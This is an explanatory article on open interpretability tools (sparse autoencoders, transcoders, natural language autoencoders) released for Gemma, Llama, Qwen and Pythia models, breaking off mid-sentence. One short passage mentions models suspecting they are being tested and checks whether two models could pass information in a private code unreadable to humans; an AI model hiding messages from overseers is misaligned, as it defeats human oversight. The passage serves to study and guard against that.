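# Interpretability tools released for particular open model families, and how they tie research to those models

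## What are these releases, and why does each fit only one model?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence lets them do with it. People can use the parameters to study what happens inside the model, but this is difficult because the internals are long lists of unlabelled numbers. For some models, researchers have published tools that break those numbers into more readable pieces. A companion release is a tool of this kind, made for one particular model or model family and published for others to use. A model family is a group of models that one developer releases under one name, usually in several sizes. Sometimes the developer supplies the tools, as Google DeepMind (2024) did with Gemma Scope, a collection for its own Gemma 2 family. Often outsiders build them, as He, Shu and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University and two Shanghai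 institutes did in *Llama Scope* for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A student with one graphics card (GPU) can study what Gemma 2 2B represents internally while it processes a sentence. The model's 2.6 billion parameters take up about 5 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a gaming card. *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024), a Stanford notebook, provides code that downloads the model and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for one of its layers, then gives the model a question about travelling through time by wormhole. The SAE has a dictionary of about 16,000 features, each of which may match a recognisable concept, and the code lists the ones active at each token (a word or piece of a word). After the marker that opens the text, between 47 and 93 features exceed a strength of 1 at each token, and feature 10004 is the strongest at three tokens. Wu then adds a large amount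 of feature 10004 to the chat version of the model while it answers a question about dog breeds, and the answer drifts into a "Space-travel, time-travel" doodle. A student can do all of this within an hour, and one without a GPU can still browse features in the online demos at Neuronpedia.

The student can't start there with a model that has no SAE. Wu's code extends to other models, but the notebook needs an SAE that somebody has already trained. Google's *Gemma Scope* page links to a tutorial on training one, but cost might be an obstacle, and the estimates vary a lot. Adam Karvonen, who works on an open training library, estimates that training six SAEs of about 16,000 features each on Gemma 2 2B takes roughly six hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer card, or $1.20. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs for 30 SAEs on the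 same model, and 60 hours for 30 on the larger Gemma 2 9B. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports around 24 hours for a single SAE on one A100, another data-centre GPU.

Karvonen's figure is for a short run on 200 million tokens of text. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used 4 billion tokens for each SAE of that size, so at Karvonen's rate the six SAEs would need 120 hours. A new SAE also has no labels, so nobody yet knows what its feature 10004 stands for. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) lists both training and labelling as work that researchers normally repeat for every model. A student could train a rough SAE for one layer over a weekend for little money, but a checked set covering every layer takes far more computing. Gemma Scope as a whole took more than a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3.

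### What the tools take apart

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that each of the model's vectors has 2,304 numbers. The vector that the model computes at a given layer and token is called an activation.

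Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ, with the normalisation steps left out, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

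where h′(ℓ) is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream. Later layers get their information about earlier ones through it, which makes it a natural place to attach a tool.

Developers often release a model in two versions. The base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The instruct model is the base model after further training to follow instructions. Most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on base models. Wu's dog-breed experiment used one of these SAEs on the instruct version. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that such reuse works because the further training mostly re-weights features the base model already had.

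Researchers don't simply look at the 2,304 entries one by one because a single entry rarely stands for a single thing. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothesis, called superposition, that a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have entries. It can do this by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. If that is right, directions are the useful units to study, and researchers have to find them first.

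### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

An SAE is a small network that tries to do this. It takes an activation x, with n entries, and computes a much longer list z of M feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Then it tries to rebuild x from z. The two steps are the encoder and the decoder:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Row i of the matrix W_enc is the direction used to detect feature i, and multiplying it by the activation measures how far the activation points that way. Column i of W_dec is the direction the decoder adds back, in proportion to the strength of feature i. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) calls these the detection direction and the representation direction. They may differ somewhat after training. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. In the published Gemma Scope files, Lieberum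 and colleagues folded the subtraction of b_dec into b_enc, so users can apply W_enc directly to x and get the same strengths.

The function σ makes z sparse. If σ is TopK, it keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. If it is JumpReLU, it keeps every entry that exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, so the number of active features can change from token to token.

Training pulls in two directions. Lieberum and colleagues minimise

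‖x − x′‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many features. Without the right-hand term, the SAE could copy x perfectly and reveal nothing, because 16,384 features are enough to store the positive and negative parts of each of the 2,304 entries separately. Raising λ leaves fewer features to look through at each token but makes the copy worse. (TopK needs no λ, since K fixes the number of features directly.) Lieberum and colleagues test how much a bad copy matters by replacing x with x′ while the model runs and measuring how much worse it predicts text. No single setting is right for every purpose, so they published several SAEs for each location. The one in Wu's notebook averages about 71 active features per token.

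These formulas include no concepts. People or other language models label a feature afterwards by examining the texts on which it is strongest and proposing a description.

A transcoder uses nearly the same arithmetic as an SAE, but instead of reproducing its own input, it takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that leaves it. With an SAE on the MLP's output, a researcher can identify the features present after the MLP has acted but can't see how the MLP produced them. A transcoder can replace the MLP, so the researcher can trace a computation from features on one side of it to features on the other. This helps researchers search for circuits, which are sets of model components shown to carry out a particular task together.

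Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders harmed Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did, at equal sparsity. Earlier work on the much smaller GPT-2 Small had found the reverse. Lieberum and colleagues offer several explanations, including an implementation error in either their work or the earlier work, but don't settle on one.

### How large an SAE is

An SAE is a small network only in relative terms. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with a dictionary of 16,384 features has an encoder matrix of 16,384 × 2,304 entries, about 37.7 million, and a decoder matrix of the same size. Together they contain 75.5 million weights, which take up about 300 megabytes at 32 bits each. The offsets and thresholds add only about 35,000 numbers.

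Those 75.5 million weights cover one location in one layer. SAEs for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers have 26 × 75.5 million, or 1.96 billion, weights in total, about three quarters as many as Gemma 2 2B itself. Gemma Scope also includes a few wider SAEs with about a million features each. By the same calculation, one of these for Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the model.

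Training also takes a lot of storage. Lieberum and colleagues kept activations on disk because running the model again for every new SAE would have taken more compute. Activations for 8 billion tokens from one location in Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes. Training SAEs takes so much work that groups have good reason to share and reuse the results.

### Why an SAE fits one set of weights

Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both have a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. An SAE trained on one will run on the other without an error message because its matrices have the right shape. But the output will be meaningless, even though it will list active features with their strengths and, if the SAE came with labels, a description of each.

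A toy case shows what goes wrong. Suppose model A has a residual stream only two numbers wide. French text moves the activation along the direction (1, 0), and computer code moves it along (0, 1). An SAE trained on A finds both directions. The strength of its "French" feature is the first number, the strength of its "code" feature is the second, and negative values become zero. Now let model B be a copy of A in which everything in the residual stream has turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees. French now lies along (0, 1), and code lies along (−1, 0). Here is A's SAE applied to both models:

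| Text | Activation in A | Active feature | Activation in B | Active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 0) | "French", strength 3 | (0, 3) | "code", strength 3 |
| Computer code | (0, 3) | "code", strength 3 | (−3, 0) | none |

On model B, the SAE labels French text as code and detects nothing in actual code. Reconstruction error wouldn't reliably reveal the mistake. For the French text, the decoder returns (0, 3), which matches the input exactly even though the label is wrong.

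Model B might look like a contrivance, since one could suspect that turning the insides of a model would ruin it. It needn't change the model's behaviour at all. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for transformers that use a normalisation step called RMSNorm, as Llama models do. Take any rotation Q. Apply Q to every matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, including the one that produces the initial vectors, and apply the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, to every matrix that takes its input from the stream. Within each layer the two cancel, so attention and the MLP do the same calculations as before. The only thing standing between them is the normalisation. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, and since rotation leaves length alone,

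RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x)

Real models also multiply the normalised vector by learned scale factors, which have to be merged into the neighbouring matrices before the rotation. Gemma 2 has extra scale factors after attention and after the MLP that can't be merged, so an exact rotated copy of it would need additional matrices. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the same result while studying how to tell whether one model derives from another, which a rotation makes harder because it leaves the outputs unchanged.

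Two models can give identical answers to every prompt and still need different SAEs, because an SAE fits the particular arrangement of activations that one training run produced. The residual stream has no special axes that would make two runs produce the same arrangement.

Llama and Qwen differ much more than A and B do. They had different training data and random starting points, they split text into tokens differently, and no rotation converts one exactly into the other. The mismatch is worse in high dimensions because random directions overlap less. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions, a measure of overlap that runs from −1 to 1, is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in size. If the two models' directions for French are unrelated, Llama's French detector picks up less than 2% of the French signal in Qwen, mixed with small contributions from everything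 else present.

An SAE still returns features when it receives a vector from the wrong model or layer. A TopK SAE generally returns K of them whatever the vector. Unfamiliar input can also affect an SAE used on the right model and layer. In a small example in Wu's notebook, 7,017 features exceed a strength of 1 at the marker that opens the text, compared with fewer than a hundred at every other token. Lieberum and colleagues had left those markers out of the training data.

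Even on a single model, each SAE file has its own feature numbering. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, often fewer than half of the features recur. Someone who trains a new SAE on Gemma 2 2B shouldn't expect to find time travel at number 10004, and may not find a matching feature at all. Researchers therefore need the same file to directly check a result about numbered features.

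Ognev and colleagues have come closest to making one SAE serve several models. Their single dictionary covers four base models of about a billion parameters each, from four different families, and keeps 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieve. The models share only the list of features and their descriptions, which would save a good deal of labelling. Each model still needs its own encoder and decoder, so adding a fifth model would require training another pair.

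### Three ties of different strength

SAEs and transcoders are learned tools that fit one set of weights more tightly than any other kind of companion release. Retraining the model from a new random start is enough to make them useless. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train new ones. He et al. needed no help from inside Meta to train SAEs on every layer of a Llama model.

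Saved training checkpoints are tied to a model in another way. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters at one point, here usually during training, and researchers can use a series of them to watch an ability form. The best-known collection comes from Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Checkpoints don't have to be fitted to a model, since they are the model at earlier stages, but outsiders can't produce them afterward. If the developer didn't save or publish them, the only way to get a comparable series is to train a model again from the beginning, which yields a different model.

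Of the three, support in a software library is tied most loosely to a particular model. Libraries such as TransformerLens name the places inside a model where a researcher can read or change activations. These places are called hook points, and a typical name is "blocks.0.hook_mlp_out", for the output of the MLP in the first layer. The names depend on the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, and not on the values of its weights. Once a programmer has adapted the library to an architecture, it works with every model built that way. Adapting it requires writing code but no training run, though the code takes some care. For example, the TransformerLens code that Lieberum and colleagues provide for Gemma 2 turns off two of the library's usual simplifications because they would be invalid for that architecture. According to Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to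 the SAELens library, a researcher needs to specify little more than a model name, a hook point and a body of text to start training an SAE.

The difference shows when a new model comes out. The Hugging Face page for the instruct version of Gemma 4 12B gives a few lines of instructions for loading the model with a standard library. Below them, in *SAE for this model?*, a user named joggyback, who could already run the model, asks for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which someone has to train.

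## What do the Gemma, Llama and Qwen suites contain?

Gemma, Llama and Qwen each have at least one published suite, a large set of SAEs and related tools that covers nearly every layer of a model. Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer suite. Alibaba's Qwen team built a suite for its own models and describes it in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Llama Scope is the only one of the four suites that the model's developer didn't make. Its code is published by He and colleagues under the name OpenMOSS, a group centred on Fudan University.

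| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes | Alibaba's Qwen team |
| Release | July 2024 | December 2025 | October 2024 | April 2026, paper in May |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B |
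| Version | Base, plus three layers of the 9B instruct model | Base and instruct | Base | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B (instruct) |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All | All | All |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | The same three, transcoders, and tools that span layers | The same three and transcoders | Residual stream |
| Features per dictionary | 16K to 1M | 16K to 1M | 32K or 128K | 32K to 128K |
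| Sparsity rule | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | TopK, with K at 50 or 100 |
| Training text | 4 to 16 billion tokens like Gemma 1's pretraining text | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining text; chats for instruct models | SlimPajama, a public collection | 0.5 billion tokens of Qwen's own pretraining data |

The three teams count their SAEs differently, which makes the published totals hard to compare. Lieberum et al. give "more than 400" for Gemma Scope. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have 68 layers in total, and two standard dictionary sizes at three sites per layer make 408 SAEs. Counting every sparsity level separately brings the total to over 2,000. He et al. count 256 for Llama Scope (32 layers × 4 sites × 2 sizes), a quarter of which are transcoders. The Qwen team counts 14 "groups", each with one SAE for every layer of a model. Its seven models have 272 layers in total and two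 groups each, so Qwen-Scope contains 544 separate SAEs.

### The two Gemma suites

Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 2B and 9B far more thoroughly than the 27B model, for which Lieberum et al. trained SAEs at only three of 46 layers. At each layer of the two smaller models, they attached SAEs to the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention heads, which are parallel units inside attention. The attention SAEs read the heads' outputs before the model mixes them, so a user can see which heads a feature draws on. In Llama Scope, He et al. attached the attention SAEs after this mixing, so the term "attention SAE" means slightly different things in the two suites.

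Lieberum and colleagues also trained a series of dictionaries at one middle layer of each of the two smaller models, with sizes doubling from about 16,000 features to 524,000. The series was meant to help researchers study feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Nobody knows in advance which size is right, and the extra features in a larger dictionary may represent common combinations of the smaller dictionary's features instead of new concepts.

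The SAEs were trained on text from the same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining data, which is private and mostly English. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions worsened on several kinds of text when the SAEs' copies replaced its activations. The predictions worsened least on a set of mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect that the mostly English training text explains the Europarl result. Someone using Gemma Scope to study how Gemma handles Finnish would probably get less accurate copies of the activations.

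Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk for the whole suite. They estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they built servers that let several training runs share the same stream of data. In their announcement, they estimated that the suite took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for generating text labels from a larger model. That is a modest addition for a company that has just trained the model, but few university groups could afford it.

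Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters, according to its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The company believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the suite has SAEs at three sites in each of the 62 layers, in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity. That makes 744 SAEs, not counting the transcoders or the more detailed sets at four selected layers. McDougall and colleagues also supply matching versions of all these tools for the instruct model.

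They also changed how they set sparsity. With the penalty in the first suite, a researcher had to try different values of λ and see how many features each one left active. The new penalty includes a target number, L*:

‖x − x′‖² + λ × (2/L*) × (number of non-zero entries in z − L*)²

The penalty grows when the SAE uses more or fewer features than its target, which ranges from 10 to 150 active features per token. For a few configurations, McDougall and colleagues publish SAEs trained from more than one random seed, so users can check whether a feature recurs across seeds.

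The training text for instruct SAEs also changed. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues had trained a few instruct SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in chat markers. McDougall and colleagues instead took user prompts from two public collections, had Gemma 3 write the replies, and continued training the base-model SAEs on activations from these conversations. Starting from the base SAEs saves time and lets researchers compare the two versions more directly.

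### Tools that span several layers

A model may build up one concept over several layers. If each layer has a separate SAE, pieces of that concept end up under different feature numbers. Gemma Scope 2 includes three kinds of tool meant to deal with this.

The simplest is the skip-transcoder. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a transcoder's features are a wasteful way to represent it. A skip-transcoder adds a direct path:

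y′ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

Here x is the vector entering the MLP, y′ is the predicted output and W_skip is a learned matrix that handles the linear part, leaving the features to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding this matrix made predictions more accurate at the same sparsity. It follows from the formula that whatever passes through W_skip has no feature labels, which is a disadvantage.

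A crosscoder works like an SAE for several layers at once. In the version McDougall and colleagues trained, each feature reads from one layer and can help rebuild the activations at that layer and later ones, but not earlier ones, which matches the order in which the model computes. Each crosscoder covers four layers, spread from 25% to 85% of the way through the model.

A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLPs, and it covers every layer. Researchers use it to draw a graph of the features that led to a particular next word. On one test prompt with Gemma 3 1B, the cross-layer transcoder's graph accounted for the same share of the influence on the answer with fewer features than the graph from single-layer transcoders. But the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, since features at one layer can write to many others. This is probably why Google DeepMind supplies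 cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. The larger Gemma 3 models, whose behaviour is more interesting, have only single-layer transcoders and four-layer crosscoders.

To limit the compute needed for training, McDougall and colleagues started the multi-layer tools from trained single-layer SAEs. Joining those SAEs directly would have filled the new dictionary with duplicates, so they went through the layers from first to last, and each time they chose a feature, they excluded the most similar feature in each later layer.

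### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

Llama Scope covers one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in great detail. By the same calculation as for Gemma 2 2B, its 256 dictionaries contain about 172 billion weights, more than twenty times as many as the model itself. He et al. trained them on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and papers. Other groups can get this text, but not the text used to train the Google or Alibaba suites.

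He and colleagues trained the SAEs with TopK, then converted them to JumpReLU with a threshold that leaves 50 features active on average. With a threshold, each feature's presence depends only on its own strength, whereas under TopK a feature can disappear from a token merely because 50 others are stronger there. They checked a sample of features by hand and could find no meaning in about 10% of them.

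Qwen-Scope covers more models, but all its SAEs are trained on the residual stream. A user can see which features are present after a layer but can't separate attention's contribution from the MLP's. The suite has no transcoders, so a researcher who wants to trace a computation through Qwen's MLPs has to find transcoders elsewhere or train them.

Two of the seven models in the Qwen suite are mixture-of-experts models, which the other three suites don't cover. In such a model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The name Qwen3-30B-A3B means the model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. All the experts add their output to the same residual stream, so an ordinary SAE can still be attached at a single place. The Qwen team gave these two models an extra-wide dictionary of 131,072 features, 64 times the width of the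 stream. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one such SAE has about 537 million weights, and the SAEs for all 48 layers together have nearly 26 billion, almost as many as the model itself.

Alibaba Cloud reports that the Qwen team trained its SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from each model's own pretraining data. SlimPajama, by contrast, is only an outside approximation of Meta's data. Lieberum and colleagues used 8 to 32 times as many tokens per SAE as the Qwen team. The token counts alone don't settle which suite is better, and the makers' own quality scores don't either, because each team measured its SAEs on its own text.

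### What outsiders have added

Other groups have since made tools for the same families. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes two SAEs that Goodfire, an interpretability company, published in January 2025. The SAE for the 8B model covers layer 19, with about 91 active features per token, and the one for the 70B model covers layer 50, with about 121. Both build on an earlier Goodfire SAE trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Researchers using Llama 3.1 8B can therefore choose between SAEs for every layer from He and colleagues, trained on general text, and a single-layer SAE from Goodfire, which set out to study chat. They have no such choice for the 70B model, because the largest model in the four suites is Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.

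Qwen models also have SAEs from outside the Qwen team. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a post on Neuronpedia's blog, lists middle-layer SAEs by Adam Karvonen for four Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B, alongside three from Qwen-Scope.

The same post introduces a newer kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic released in May 2026 for Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and some other open models. An NLA turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, without anyone having to label features first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how NLAs work.

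An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The researchers insert the activation at one position in the prompt, in place of a word's vector, and the verbaliser writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that explanation alone. It needs only the layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear step that outputs the vector.

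If h is the activation and h′ is the reconstruction, training tries to make ‖h − h′‖² small. The idea is that an explanation must contain information about the activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect copy.

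Training has two stages. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. For the first stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which typically brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The second stage used no summaries. The verbaliser wrote several explanations for each activation, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write the kind that led to a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor continued to train. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

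That cost is for one layer. The NLAs on Neuronpedia read layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B, both about two thirds of the way through. They are also slow to run, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens to explain one token, while an SAE needs only a matrix multiplication per token. Neuronpedia's default limit is 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, for a total of 1,920 tokens, or around three pages of text.

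### When an explanation is wrong

NLAs confabulate, meaning they invent details in their explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on a text about Korean historical records, and its explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. In a test with a rhyme about a rabbit, an explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt.

The training method does little to prevent this, because its reward depends only on the distance between two vectors. An explanation can contain a falsehood and still score well. A wrong detail on the right subject may even help. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, an explanation that names the wrong king still gives the reconstructor the right subject, Korean kings. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, the reconstruction worsened most if the claim was true, less if it was false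 but related to the text, and least if it was false and unrelated. The pattern was too noisy to identify the false claims in a given explanation, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

Two suggested rules of thumb for judging NLA explanations are that claims about the general theme are right more often than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Both rules are based on an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and on claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Researchers usually want to know things that can't be checked this way, such as whether the model suspects that it's taking a test. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out.

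The method could also fail if the two models used a private code, passing information through odd word choices that mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

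Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, recommends confirming a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it. This is fairly easy on Gemma 3 27B because Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for every layer, including the one the NLA reads. It is harder on Llama 3.3 70B, where Goodfire's SAE reads layer 50 and the NLA reads layer 53, so the two tools never describe exactly the same activation.

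### What the makers want

Google DeepMind is open about wanting researchers to choose its models. In their announcement of the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues hope "to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". They also hope outside researchers will use the suite to make AI safer. Their paper lists open problems, such as finding out how Gemma 2 2B does addition. McDougall and colleagues' list in the Gemma Scope 2 paper puts less emphasis on new SAE designs and more on using SAEs to explain strange behaviour in real models.

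The Qwen team has a more commercial use in mind, presenting SAEs as tools for developing models. Its examples include stopping a model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer and finding benchmarks that test the same abilities. It also invites outsiders to study "Qwen-series models more deeply". Alibaba benefits if they do, because a method that fixes a fault in Qwen3 may also help with the next Qwen model.

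He and colleagues had no model of their own to promote. They wanted to spare other groups from training the same SAEs, and hoped a shared set would become a "common language" for comparing results. They describe Llama 3.1 8B as "widely used". Goodfire similarly refers to "leading open models", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to "popular" ones. When outsiders build tools for a model because many people already use it, they give other researchers another reason to choose it.

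Goodfire says it wants to speed up interpretability research, but the release also serves its business. The same SAEs run inside Ember, its paid service for inspecting and steering models, and the announcement directs readers to Ember's documentation to get started. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't run an NLA on Claude. By releasing NLAs for Gemma and Llama, Anthropic lets other researchers try the method and improve it. Lin and Chanin invite anyone who trains an NLA to submit it to Neuronpedia for hosting.

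These statements show that at least one developer saw a companion release as a way to draw research towards its own model, but they are not evidence of what the releases achieved.

### Who may use them, and for what

Both Gemma suites carry the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets people copy, change and sell the material as long as they credit the source. Gemma 2 has a custom licence from Google, as Lieberum and colleagues note in a footnote. This matters because the SAEs are of little use without the model. A company could use a Gemma Scope feature to steer a chatbot it sells, but the chatbot would have to run on Gemma 2 and would therefore be subject to Google's terms.

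Qwen's tool has stricter licence terms than its models. Qwen releases its open-weight models under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but its model card for one of the Qwen-Scope releases lists a licence called "qwen". Alibaba has used that name before for its *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request permission for commercial use. If the SAE files carry the same text, the clause would affect only the largest firms.

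The card also forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", which could affect many more people. Violators lose their authorisation automatically. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which recommends Qwen-Scope for steering models and improving them in training. A start-up that suppresses a Chinese-language feature to keep its English chatbot from switching languages is following one of the paper's own examples, but it is also changing what the model does for a purpose other than research. The card leaves the final interpretation to the project's owner, so a cautious company would ask the owner first, while academic users have less to worry about.

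He et al. call Llama Scope open-source, and Goodfire says the same of its SAEs. That label alone doesn't settle what users may do, so anyone planning to redistribute or sell something built on either should check the licence in the download repository. Llama itself comes under Meta's community licence, so, as with Gemma, there are terms for the model as well as for the SAEs.

An NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor are altered copies of the model, so the developer's rules for modified versions probably apply to them directly. An SAE may be in a different legal position because it contains none of the model's parameters.

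## What does the Pythia suite make possible?

The suites for Gemma, Llama and Qwen cover models that have finished training. A researcher can use them to find a feature for French text, but not to learn when that feature formed or what data the model had been trained on by then. Answering those questions requires checkpoints saved during training, which EleutherAI made Pythia to provide. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. They saved 154 checkpoints of each of the 16 models, or 2,464 in total, and released them all under Apache 2.0.

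EleutherAI has trained the suite more than once. Its model card, *Pythia-70M*, recommends the current version, which corrects some inconsistent settings, to new users. The two versions score the same on benchmarks, but their weights differ, so an SAE made for one may not fit the other.

### What a fixed reading order allows

At every step, each model trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A full run has 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues saved each model before training, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and after every thousandth step.

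All Pythia models that use the same version of the Pile were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published a tool that reconstructs each batch, so a researcher can look up exactly what text had been used to train both the 70M and the 12B model by step 5,000. Nobody outside Google or Meta can do this for Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1.

Knowing the order of the training data also lets researchers rerun part of the training with one thing changed. Biderman and colleagues took models of four sizes back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training. Because nothing else changed, they could attribute any difference in the final models to the pronouns. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links pronouns to stereotyped occupations, all four retrained models gave fewer stereotyped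 answers. The 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite.

They also tested whether models memorise text from late in training more often, which they expected because the text that follows has less time to overwrite it or blend it in. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences were spread evenly over the run, which led them to conclude that training order hardly affects memorisation. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that later studies with better methods confirmed the original expectation.

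Because all the Pythia models see the training text in the same order, a small and a large model might learn something at the same step because of the text they were both trained on at that point. To rule this out, researchers need runs with the text in a different order.

### The extra runs in PolyPythias

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supply such runs for five small sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. They trained each size nine more times with new random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the way documents were mixed into batches. With 154 checkpoints per run, the 45 new runs add 6,930 checkpoints. Counting the original runs, each of the five sizes now has ten.

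Across sizes and seeds, the models start to answer better than chance at around step 1,000. This makes it unlikely that the timing depends on a particular order of the training text, at least for models up to 410M parameters.

The runs are less consistent on individual answers. van der Wal and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers from models of the same size using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten 410M runs also had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with unusually poor scores. A researcher with only one of those runs could not have told that it was unusual. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used the extra seeds to compare attention heads across runs.

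### How to date a circuit

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), is a good example of a developmental study. Most circuit research looks only at a finished model, and they wanted to know whether its results would hold at other points in training or in a larger model.

They began with four simple tasks that earlier researchers had studied in other models. One of them is to continue the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Before choosing a next token, a model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, so they measured performance as

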